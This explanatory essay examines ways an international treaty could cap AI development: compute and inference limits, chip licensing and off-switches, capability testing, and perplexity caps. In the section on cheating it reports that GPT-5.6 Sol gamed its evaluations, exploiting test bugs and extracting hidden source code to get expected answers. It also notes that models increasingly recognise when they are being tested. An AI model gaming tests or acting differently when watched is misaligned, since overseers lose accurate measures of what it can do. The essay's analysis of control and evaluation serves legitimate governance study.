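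There may be no single rate of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the gains depend heavily on scale. The 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold improvement over ten years, but for runs of only 10¹⁶ FLOP the improvement may have been as little as 20-fold. Most of the gain at large scale came from replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer, and from better balancing model size and the amount of training data. The switch to the transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale.

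This partly helps a cap, because if new methods help mostly in very large runs, limiting the size of runs also limits what the methods can add. But 10¹⁶ is a hundred million times smaller than 10²⁴, and it is unclear how much of the effect remains near the cap. The concentration of progress in two changes is a problem for a cap, because sudden progress gives little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the necessary computation 7.2-fold, about two years of ordinary progress at once.

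### Lowering the cap by schedule or by decision

Besides restricting algorithms research, drafters can respond to algorithmic progress by lowering the cap, either on a schedule set in the treaty or whenever a governing body decides to.

Some rules proposed for automatically adjusting the threshold in ordinary regulation would not lower the cap under a ban. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold tied to the largest current model, or set at a tenth of it. Hooker would tie it to a percentile of the models released each year. Both rules follow the leading models, and a ban would forbid building new ones. A treaty would instead need a declining schedule, for example a cap that falls to a third of its previous level each year, reaching 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two.

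A schedule for lowering the cap is hard to set because the rate at which training methods will improve is uncertain. A cap that falls threefold a year falls 81-fold in four years. If methods improved only 1.6-fold a year over that time, perhaps because the treaty had slowed research, the strongest legal model would be about 12 times weaker, measured by the computation needed to train it with the original methods. The treaty would then ban work that was legal and presumably harmless when it began. If methods improved sixfold a year, the strongest legal model would be 16 times stronger by the same measure, despite the falling cap.

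Lowering the threshold by decision, rather than on a fixed schedule, lets decision-makers use new evidence. Scher and colleagues want their technical body to examine models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, partly to learn how much ability a given amount of computation now produces. Decision-makers could also consider changes that nobody could foresee when setting a schedule. Heim and Koessler argue that the pace of algorithmic progress sets only the fastest rate at which a threshold might have to fall. If societies get better at defending themselves against misuse, for instance, a model of the same ability poses less risk, and the threshold can stay where it is or even rise.

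But a decision also needs agreement, and under Scher and colleagues' text either the United States or China could veto it. A mixed rule would handle this problem better than either method alone. The cap would fall by a modest amount each year unless both governments agreed to stop it, and the technical body could propose larger cuts. Deadlock would then tighten the limit instead of letting it weaken. However, a government that came to think the cap too strict could not relax it without its rival's consent, and some governments might refuse to sign for that reason.

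### Whether computation is a good enough proxy

Heim and Koessler argue that training computation is the best available measure for identifying models that might be dangerous. They concede that it is crude, because computation correlates with a model's error on its training task, that error with ability, and ability with risk, and none of these correlations is tight. They think tests of ability track risk somewhat better, but such tests are harder to carry out, easier to game, and impossible to run before the model exists. Direct estimates of risk would be ideal but are very hard to make. An outsider can check how many operations a developer used without seeing its code or data, which is important when the parties are rivals.

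Hooker thinks the first link is already failing. Her examples are small models that beat much larger ones: Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. She credits better data and better methods of optimisation, and argues that nobody can say which abilities appear at which scale, so no particular threshold has a justification. (Hooker headed the research laboratory of Cohere, a company that builds such models, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* repeats her recommendations to policymakers.)

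Hooker's comparison is weaker than it looks, because training computation depends on the number of training tokens as well as the number of parameters. Meta trained the small Llama model on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. Falcon is 22 times larger but took only about five times as much computation, roughly 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP against 7 × 10²³. The Llama model still performed better, but it came out seven months later. This is consistent with computation mattering a great deal at any one time while methods improve quickly. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* notes that although small models sometimes beat large ones, the best language models have consistently been those with the most training computation. Hooker's example does raise a problem for a cap, because a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have banned Falcon 180B and allowed the better model.

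Extra computation during use, or inference, is a harder problem. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, a developer who uses 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation on inference can typically reduce training computation by about a factor of 100. A legal model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore perform like one trained with 10²⁶. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) treats this as a threat to the whole approach, but adds that models reach plateaus, so an old model given 100,000 times as much computation may be unable to use most of it. Every answer requires the extra computation again, so a company with millions of users could not easily work this way, but a state with one important problem might. Adding inference to the training total would not solve this neatly, because a model's legal status would then depend on how somebody uses it.

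A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would also not cover many specialised AI tools for biology, including any that could help to design a pathogen. Heim and Koessler note that biology tools, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins, generally use about a hundredth of the training computation of general-purpose models, and that the quality of their data matters much more.

The two camps differ most on the purpose of a threshold. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges its function. They want an initial filter that picks out models for notification and testing, with the real decision based on the tests. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends thresholds on similar grounds. It argues that if a rule only requires developers to register a model, the worst outcome is some unnecessary paperwork, but that the costs and benefits of a rule restricting what people may do with a model must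 be weighed carefully. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) goes further and rejects the use of computation to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. A treaty with a cap would use computation in exactly this way, so the best-known defence of computation thresholds does not extend to such a ban.

Supporters of a ban have a separate argument for capping computation. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a system can do, but nobody can predict that before training, so they limit computation instead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) likewise uses pre-training computation as a stand-in, because researchers don't yet understand safety well enough to write a rule about safety itself. If a single mistake could be irreversible, it makes sense to accept a cap that forbids many harmless models as long as it rarely lets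 a dangerous one through. For those who doubt that premise, the cap bans models like Falcon 180B for too little benefit. Hooker's evidence matters to both positions, because as small models keep improving, the cap will also fail to stop more of the dangerous ones.

### Thresholds already in law

Legislators have so far used training computation to select which models to regulate. The provider of a model above the EU's "systemic risk" threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. The provider can try to show that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can amend the threshold as methods improve.

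A fixed threshold of this kind covers more models every year. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 such models by the end of 2028, including 81 above 10²⁶. Having more reports to read gives regulators a reason to raise their thresholds, although the drafters of a cap have a reason to lower theirs.

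After the veto of SB 1047, California passed a lighter law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards that total. Developers must publish information about the safety of new models and report serious incidents, and the largest developers must also publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold and imposes similar duties. Both laws, like the EU's, allow developers to train models of any size.

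The United States had a national threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a little over a year. The Biden administration's order of October 2023 covered planned and existing models and required developers to share safety test results, but it didn't make clear whether fine-tuning counted. No known model had exceeded the threshold by the end of 2024, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

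## Capping how AI runs, and chips built to enforce it

A cap on training computation does not limit how a finished model is run. Its owner may run it on ten chips or ten thousand, at full speed. An operating cap would limit this, but existing law offers no precedent for one. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the EU's threshold, the revoked American threshold and British guidance, and found that none of them imposes any duty on inference.

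Aguirre's concern about systems that operate hundreds of times faster than people is a reason to cap running speed as well as the total computation used in training. A training cap limits what a model can learn, while a speed cap limits how much the finished model can do in an hour. A system running 300 times faster than a person could do most of a year's work in a day, and people could not check the work as it was being done.

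The most direct operating cap is a ceiling on a facility's FLOP/s, roughly the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each. A limit on the number of chips in a cluster is easier to inspect, but it allows more computing as chips get faster unless the treaty counts in H100-equivalents. Drafters can also limit bandwidth, the amount of data that passes between chips each second. Training on thousands of chips needs far more bandwidth than answering customers' queries, so this limit can hinder training without disrupting services to customers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found limits on bandwidth or delay in five.

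A treaty could also limit the numerical precision of chips. Finished models usually work well with numbers of 8 bits or fewer, but developers have mostly trained with 16, so a chip restricted to short numbers is worse for training. That gap is closing, since DeepSeek trained V3 largely in 8 bits. Under MIRI's texts, precision limits would instead separate AI from other work. A weather centre, for example, might keep its chips if they ran only the 64-bit arithmetic that simulations need and AI doesn't.

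### From speed to time and tokens

A speed cap sets the shortest time in which a facility can complete a banned training run:

T = L ÷ (u × S)

T is the time in seconds, L the training total in FLOP, S the facility's peak speed in FLOP/s, and u its utilisation, the share of the peak that the chips achieve. A thousand H100s have a peak of about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At 40 per cent utilisation they perform 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP each second and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A cautious drafter would assume full utilisation, which would shorten the time to under 12 days.

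The formula can also convert a minimum training time into a limit on computing power. For a banned run to take at least a year at 40 per cent utilisation, no facility may exceed about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, or 80 H100s. Under MIRI's limit of 16 unmonitored H100s, the run would take two years at full utilisation and five at 40 per cent.

Running a model for customers takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, compared with 6 in training. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. At 40 per cent utilisation, the facility's thousand H100s would process about 2.9 million tokens a second.

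The real figure is much lower because of memory. A model reads a customer's prompt all at once but writes its answer one token at a time, and for each new token the chips must fetch the weights from memory again, which is 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. The arithmetic circuits therefore spend much of the time waiting for data. Answering many customers in one batch lets a single fetch serve all of them, but every conversation also takes up memory, which limits the batch size.

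Scher and Thiergart cite figures showing that Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, reads prompts at about 5,000 tokens a second and writes answers at about 1,000 when run on 16 chips. If the chips were H100s, that is roughly 25 per cent of their peak for reading and 5 per cent for writing. At 5 per cent, the thousand H100s would write about 360,000 tokens a second with the smaller model. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, found the same dependence on memory when they simulated an A100, an older Nvidia chip. Cutting its memory connection to an eighth of the width reduced its speed by 51 per cent for writing tokens and 34 per cent for reading prompts.

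### Why an operating cap is harder to set

Lawful AI services need the same chips as a banned training run. Under the year-long delay described above, each facility could have up to 80 H100s and generate about 29,000 tokens a second, enough to serve roughly 1,400 customers at once at 20 tokens a second each. A company with hundreds of millions of users would have to spread its service across a great many such sites. A cap loose enough to avoid this would let a banned run finish in weeks.

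A facility's speed in FLOP/s also doesn't show what the facility is being used for. People speak at about three tokens a second, so 360,000 tokens a second is as much text as 120,000 people produce talking nonstop. The facility could run at that speed whether it was answering thousands of customers or running thousands of copies of a model on one secret project.

A speed cap also doesn't prevent longer reasoning, because the developer can wait for the extra steps. A facility under the cap can work on one problem for a month instead of an hour. A treaty could instead limit the computation used for each answer, and some of the tools for measuring it already exist. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already count the tokens a model uses for reasoning and limit how much each customer can use per minute. Ansari rated 20 methods for governing inference, 15 of which rely on technology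 already in commercial use. But none of the 20 was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, and a treaty has to bind states.

Small facilities can also be combined. Ten sites with 100 chips each have the same total speed as one with 1,000, though that matters only if they can train a model together. In ordinary training, groups of chips exchange corrections to the weights after every batch of examples. Newer methods let each group work longer between exchanges. Scher and Thiergart describe an experiment in which a model with 150 million parameters performed about as well with exchanges 500 times less frequent, and another in which a model with 1.1 billion parameters performed slightly worse with exchanges 125 times less frequent. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents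 at ordinary internet speeds. These models are small, but a cap per facility would still be unwise unless the treaty also counted cooperating sites together or restricted communication between them.

### Slowing the traffic between chips

Scher and Thiergart worked out what such a restriction might look like, using Llama 3.1 405B as their example. They divide a data centre into "pods" of 128 H100s. Chips in a pod communicate at full speed, but data entering or leaving the pod passes through a switch set to a low rate, and inspectors can check that setting.

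In ordinary training, each pod has to send corrections for all 405 billion weights, about 812 gigabytes, every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second. A pod that serves customers mostly takes in text, which comes to 85 kilobytes a second at 17 bits per token. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth.

Better methods narrow the gap. Scher and Thiergart assume that a developer could exchange corrections 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold, which would reduce the traffic to 13.1 megabytes a second. They suggest a limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) a second, which is enough for the text but would make the training run take about 100 times longer. If the 500-fold saving and the best compression they cite, 117-fold, combined fully, training would need only about 2.2 megabytes a second, and the limit would slow it 18-fold. Scher and Thiergart warn that such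 savings may not simply multiply, and they offer their limit only as an illustration.

The restriction works with chips already sold because the equipment is outside the chip. Inspectors also need no access to code or weights. But loading the Llama model into a pod at 1 megabit a second would take 75 days, so each pod would need short periods at full speed, perhaps every 48 hours. Inspectors would need cameras on the switches and shielding against hidden radio links. A government that left the treaty could restore full speed by changing the equipment back.

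A chip maker could build a similar limit into the chip. In the "Fixed Set" scheme from RAND, an American research institute, each chip receives a list of approved chips. It exchanges data with those at full speed and with all others slowly, so owners cannot join small groups into a large cluster. No chip yet enforces such a restriction. The US Commerce Department once asked for comments on a limit of 1 gigabyte a second outside the group. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this is about 76 times what an efficient distributed run needs, so it would hardly slow one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still recommends work on fixed sets, alongside licensing, to reduce risk until better controls exist.

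### Licences and off-switches

Offline licensing resembles the product keys that unlock commercial software, and some businesses already license hardware this way, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2024). Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a version for AI chips that needs only new firmware, the low-level code that controls a device. A regulator issues a small file that identifies one chip, carries a licence number and grants an allowance, such as 10¹⁵ clock cycles, about a week of continuous use. The chip checks the regulator's cryptographic signature, records the licence number so that nobody can use the file twice, and counts down as it works. At zero, it stops until it receives another licence, whereas in RAND's version it would fall to 1 per cent of its performance.

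Petrie thought in 2024 that this could be ready within a year, and that Nvidia's H100 probably had the necessary protections already. Owners of chips already sold would have to install the update. Petrie suggests that a government could compel them to, or that their warranties or future purchases could depend on it. The main weakness is physical tampering by someone with good equipment and plenty of time. Theft of the regulator's signing key would defeat the scheme altogether, and owners might stockpile licences before a cut-off.

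A licence of this sort also counts clock cycles the same way whether the chip is training a model or answering a customer's question, so it can ration or stop the chip's use but cannot enforce a training cap on its own. One remedy is to issue each new licence only after auditors have seen evidence of what the chip did under the previous one.

An "off" command cannot reach a chip in a shielded building with no internet connection, so remote shut-off has to work without one. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes chips that stop working when their permission runs out. Each new chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each controlling a simple step the chip needs, such as routing data. A block generates a random number, and the authorising body returns a licence valid only for that number. The block then allows a fixed number of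 operations and stops its step when the count reaches zero.

The design is strong because it repeats the same block many times, and an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100. But makers can only build them into new chips, and if the authorising body lost all copies of its keys, every chip that depended on them would permanently stop working. Petrie designed the blocks mainly to resist a secret private project with a billion dollars to spend, and treats a state that openly attacks its own chips as the more ambitious case, although that case matters most under a treaty.

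Cutting the power to AI chips is a cruder method, but it would work today. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if a treaty gathers all AI chips into monitored facilities, an operator can cut power to a whole site from a single point. The main reason to build on-chip controls is that lawful work could continue while they are in force.

### A supervisor beside every chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device, called a flexHEG, that could apply all of these limits. A small "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world, with both sealed in an enclosure that detects tampering. The processor can read the data and instructions that go to and from the chip, and it holds rules signed by whoever has the authority to set them. It counts the chip's operations, adds its count to those of other chips on the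 same job, and compares the total with the rules.

The processor signs a statement, for example that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train. The statement doesn't have to reveal the exact total or anything about the method. If the parties also want enforcement, the processor can block jobs that break the rules. If somebody opens the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys, and it can also be set to destroy the chip.

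Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to build these enforcement mechanisms into all the leading chips, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for the most advanced work. If chipmakers had started in April 2025, when the paper was written, the change would be complete between about 2029 and 2033.

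Adding the device to existing machines would be faster. One option is to replace the network card, which handles traffic between servers, with a card that contains the guarantee processor. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years. An attacker could separate an added part from the chip more easily than a built-in one, so the enclosure would have to be stronger. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that many of the components are used in ordinary computing, but researchers still have to adapt them to this purpose and learn how to protect them.

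Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the device is feasible, though they expect early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules. Even a perfect device could monitor only the computation. If someone uses a model to search a program for security flaws, the device cannot detect whether they intend to repair or exploit them.

The readiness ratings below come from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which assessed these types of control in April 2026.

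| Control | Can it go on chips already sold? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | Yes, by firmware update | Near-term with existing chip security; needs research to withstand a state |
| Bandwidth limits in network equipment | Yes, outside the chip | Near-term |
| Fixed groups built into chips | No | Speculative |
| Embedded off-switches | No | Needs research |
| FlexHEG | Partly, with an added processor and enclosure | Needs research |

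### Chips that only run finished models

Chips that ran models quickly but trained them slowly would remove much of the difficulty, because a state could own any number of them without coming closer to a banned training run. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart listed inference-only chips among the tools that engineers would have to start developing early. Companies sell chips designed for inference, such as Groq's LPU and Amazon's Inferentia. But a state willing to accept some inefficiency may still be able to train models on such chips, and a treaty would need good evidence that it could not.

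Training and inference overlap a great deal. About a third of the arithmetic in training is the forward pass, the same computation a model runs during inference. An inference chip would also be good at generating the attempts used in reinforcement learning.

Simulations by Ma and colleagues suggest a way to slow training while leaving the writing of answers almost as fast. When they cut the A100's shared cache, a small, fast memory on the chip, to an eighth of its size, the chip lost 80 per cent of its speed at reading prompts but only 3 per cent at writing tokens. Training handles text in large batches, much as prompt reading does, so a smaller cache might slow it too. This is only an inference, because they simulated running models, not training them. The change would also slow any service that reads long documents.

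### One state's control, another's back door

In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip, made for the Chinese market, had a back door (a hidden way for outsiders to gain access or control). American legislators had proposed requiring location checks on exported chips, and the regulator also cited claims that remote shut-off technology was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches.

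The summons did not establish that the H20 had any such feature, but it is good evidence of how a government reacts when it suspects that a rival can track or stop its chips. Under a treaty, that government would have to accept the feature openly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives this as the main objection to remote disablement, ahead of any technical problem, because whoever can switch off the chips has power over every country that depends on them.

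As one remedy, Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole flexHEG design and letting experts from each side question every choice in it and take apart random samples of finished chips to check that they match the design. Petrie and Aarne add that a device could contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and act only when two agree, so that one dishonest supplier could not control it. The mechanism that destroys a chip after tampering would have no connection to the guarantee processor, which should prevent anyone from triggering it remotely.

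Another option is to share the keys, so that a licence or a change of rules needs signatures from several states. If every party must approve a rule change, a disagreement leaves the old rules in place. But if every party must approve each licence, any one of them can stop all the chips by refusing to sign, and if a licence needs only a majority, the majority can switch off a rival's chips.

A more modest option is to let the device report but never block. Petrie and colleagues argue that this gives states no coercive power they did not already have. It should be much easier for a government in China's position to accept, but a state could then break the cap whenever it was prepared to be caught. On-chip enforcement would not bind the strongest states forever either, because a country that can make its own advanced chips could eventually leave the treaty by producing them without the device.

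## Capping by what a system can do

Treaty drafters worry about what an AI system can do, and training totals and running speeds are only proxies for that. A treaty could instead restrict abilities directly, for example by banning any model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help, however little computation went into it. The ban would apply to old and new models, including small specialised tools and large general systems, but it would not cover a large, mediocre model such as Falcon 180B. Better training methods would not weaken the ban, because testers would measure what a model can do regardless of how the developer achieved it.

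The drawback is that somebody has to measure the ability, and test results from 2026 show how hard that is.

### Setting the limit and testing against it

Drafters would start by choosing tasks that represent the danger. For hacking, one candidate is Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building. AISI added no deliberate weaknesses and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and that the median run took about 15 hours and $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

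Testers then need to draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. They may have to supply tools, allow long reasoning and use a version without safeguards. AISI tested the OpenAI models without the protections in the public versions, and it still describes the results as a minimum estimate of what the models can do. OpenAI went further with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, retraining it as an attacker might to see whether it would reach the company's "High" level of risk in hacking or in biology and chemistry. OpenAI concluded that the model did not reach that level.

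Showing that a model cannot do a task, as a cap requires, takes many more attempts than showing that it can, for which 12 successes in 12 attempts are good evidence. If a model succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model with a 22 per cent success rate would still fail 12 times in a row about 5 per cent of the time, so a model that failed all 12 attempts might succeed in one of the next five. To rule out a success rate of 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need 299 failures in a row, which would cost about $50,000 for a single task at $168 a run.

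The cap also needs a safety margin, because other people may find better ways to use the model than the testers did. A cautious rule would compare the cap with the top of the test's margin of error instead of the best estimate. Testers would have to repeat the tests whenever somebody gave the model new tools, more time to reason or further training.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. Winning these games is not a dangerous ability, but the results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 show how much a score depends on the test set-up. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published scores of 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent for the model on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

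The two set-ups used different harnesses, the programs that present the task to a model and carry out its moves. With the "Standard" harness, the model carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. The "Provider Adapter" harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, using features OpenAI had designed for the model. The higher-scoring set-up also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

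The amount of reasoning also affected the score. On the Standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5 per cent at the low setting to 62.7 per cent at the maximum, but it was 35.2 per cent with no reasoning. On the other harness, every setting scored at least 96.7 per cent, and the best result came from the second-highest setting below the maximum. Testers therefore cannot assume that the highest settings will show the model's best performance.

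A treaty that capped scores at 70 per cent would have allowed Astra with one harness and banned it with the other. ARC Prize will keep publishing both results, because testing through an identical interface allows a fair comparison between companies. The higher score is more useful for a cap, since a government with an important task would use the best harness it could get. But the developer often designs that harness, and a cap would give the developer a reason to withhold it from testers.

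Inspectors would also need their own record of the results. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found five figures altered after publication. Astra's hallucination rate, which measures how often it presents false statements as fact, went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back.

### When cheating decides the score

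Testers also have to agree on what counts as success. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model often exploited bugs in the test or used forbidden strategies. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had run on the same harness.

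The estimate then depended on how METR treated those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Under a treaty limit of 24 hours, the model would be legal by the first estimate and illegal by the other two. The cautious rule would ban it even by the first, because that estimate's interval extends to 40 hours. METR considers none of the figures robust. According to The Decoder, only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, so estimates at the upper end rest on very little data. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the model is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by METR's usual method.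 Partly on the basis of other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants honest work. It is less suitable for a treaty concerned with loss of control, because a model that finds flaws in its test environment has shown a relevant skill. But counting those attempts as successes would credit the model with long tasks it never did. It would be better to score cheating separately and set a separate limit for it.

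METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report. METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information. Treaty inspectors could not accept that condition. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a low score is weaker evidence of what a model can do than a high one.

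### Thresholds that companies already use

Developers already sort their models by ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for severe risks, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a Critical model, it requires such safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release. A model is Critical for hacking if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

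In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached this level. It slowed the release and continued testing. It also tightened security with isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the weights, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later it released Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

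A treaty cap at the Critical level would have made Astra illegal on 1 September. OpenAI's threshold only required more protection before the model went on sale. The company took about three weeks to move from suspicion to a decision. A treaty would have to settle whether a model may run while testers decide, and probably who bears the losses if they are wrong.

OpenAI also writes the rules that bind it. It was already rewriting the framework in August, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which again reached the Critical level for hacking. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's assessment that this was also its first public release at the High level for AI self-improvement, which covers AI's ability to advance AI research.

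Anthropic has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for help with novel ones (CB-2). In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which describes the models' tests and safeguards, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2. Anthropic made this judgment alone, and two competent inspectors might disagree over such a judgment. Rival governments would need to agree in advance on the tasks and scores that determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

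### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal record of perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and as a measure it lies somewhere between training computation and tested ability. Pachocki argued that developers should use it to compare models and inform shared safety standards. He acknowledged that the figures would help OpenAI's competitors but thought the need for common safety measures was more urgent.

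A base model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its log-perplexity is

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here n is the number of tokens in the test text, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came at position i. The perplexity is e^L. Lower is better for both. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of ln 2, or 0.69.

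OpenAI's figures fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and are below 0.8 for recent models. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI says its models began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics consistently at around 0.76. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent at 0.76, and would be about 50 per cent between 0.68 and 0.7. These small differences apparently correspond to large differences in what the finished models can do.

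Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One milestone could be a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. His proposal sets no first limit or date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal also does not specify how to measure the milestone or who would verify it.

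Perplexity has two advantages as a treaty limit. A developer can calculate it during pre-training, so an inspector could stop a run before the model was finished. It also accounts for better pre-training methods, because a model that reaches a given perplexity with half the computation still reaches the limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to computation alone for much the same reason.

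The worst fault of a perplexity cap is that it doesn't measure gains made after pre-training. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's graph shows little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the finished models improved enormously. A cap set just below GPT-4's level in 2023 might have permitted much of that progress.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap based on perplexity. Using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he modelled how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, depended on base-model perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models as a group rose by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 per cent of the progress would have continued under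 a cap. Ivanov warns that the result may not hold for closed models, or if a cap leads developers to put more effort into post-training. That extra effort would probably make the cap weaker than his estimate suggests.

Comparing developers is also difficult because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the −ln pᵢ terms sum to 900 for each. If one developer divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 0.69, and the second is inside Pachocki's window. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, raises this objection about Anthropic, which uses more tokens per word than OpenAI. Dividing the sum by the number of characters instead would remove the distortion, and Ivanov made a correction of this kind.

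The choice of test text is another problem, since OpenAI used a held-out sample of its own code, which outsiders cannot see. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). Ivanov found that using code, web text or other material made little difference to his result. Even on shared text, though, perplexity can be misleading, because it depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a model with lower perplexity is not always more accurate.

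Larsen and colleagues worry more about developers gaming the measure. In their deliberately silly example, a model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, yet could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones they might have to read the training code, inspect the data and briefly retrain the model to bring out hidden ability.

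They also expect an "overhang" of better training methods that developers have discovered but are not allowed to use. If a developer broke the limit, or someone stole the methods, progress could quickly return close to its earlier course. They still favour the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would gain time and developers could amend it. A treaty could use perplexity as a second limit alongside training computation.

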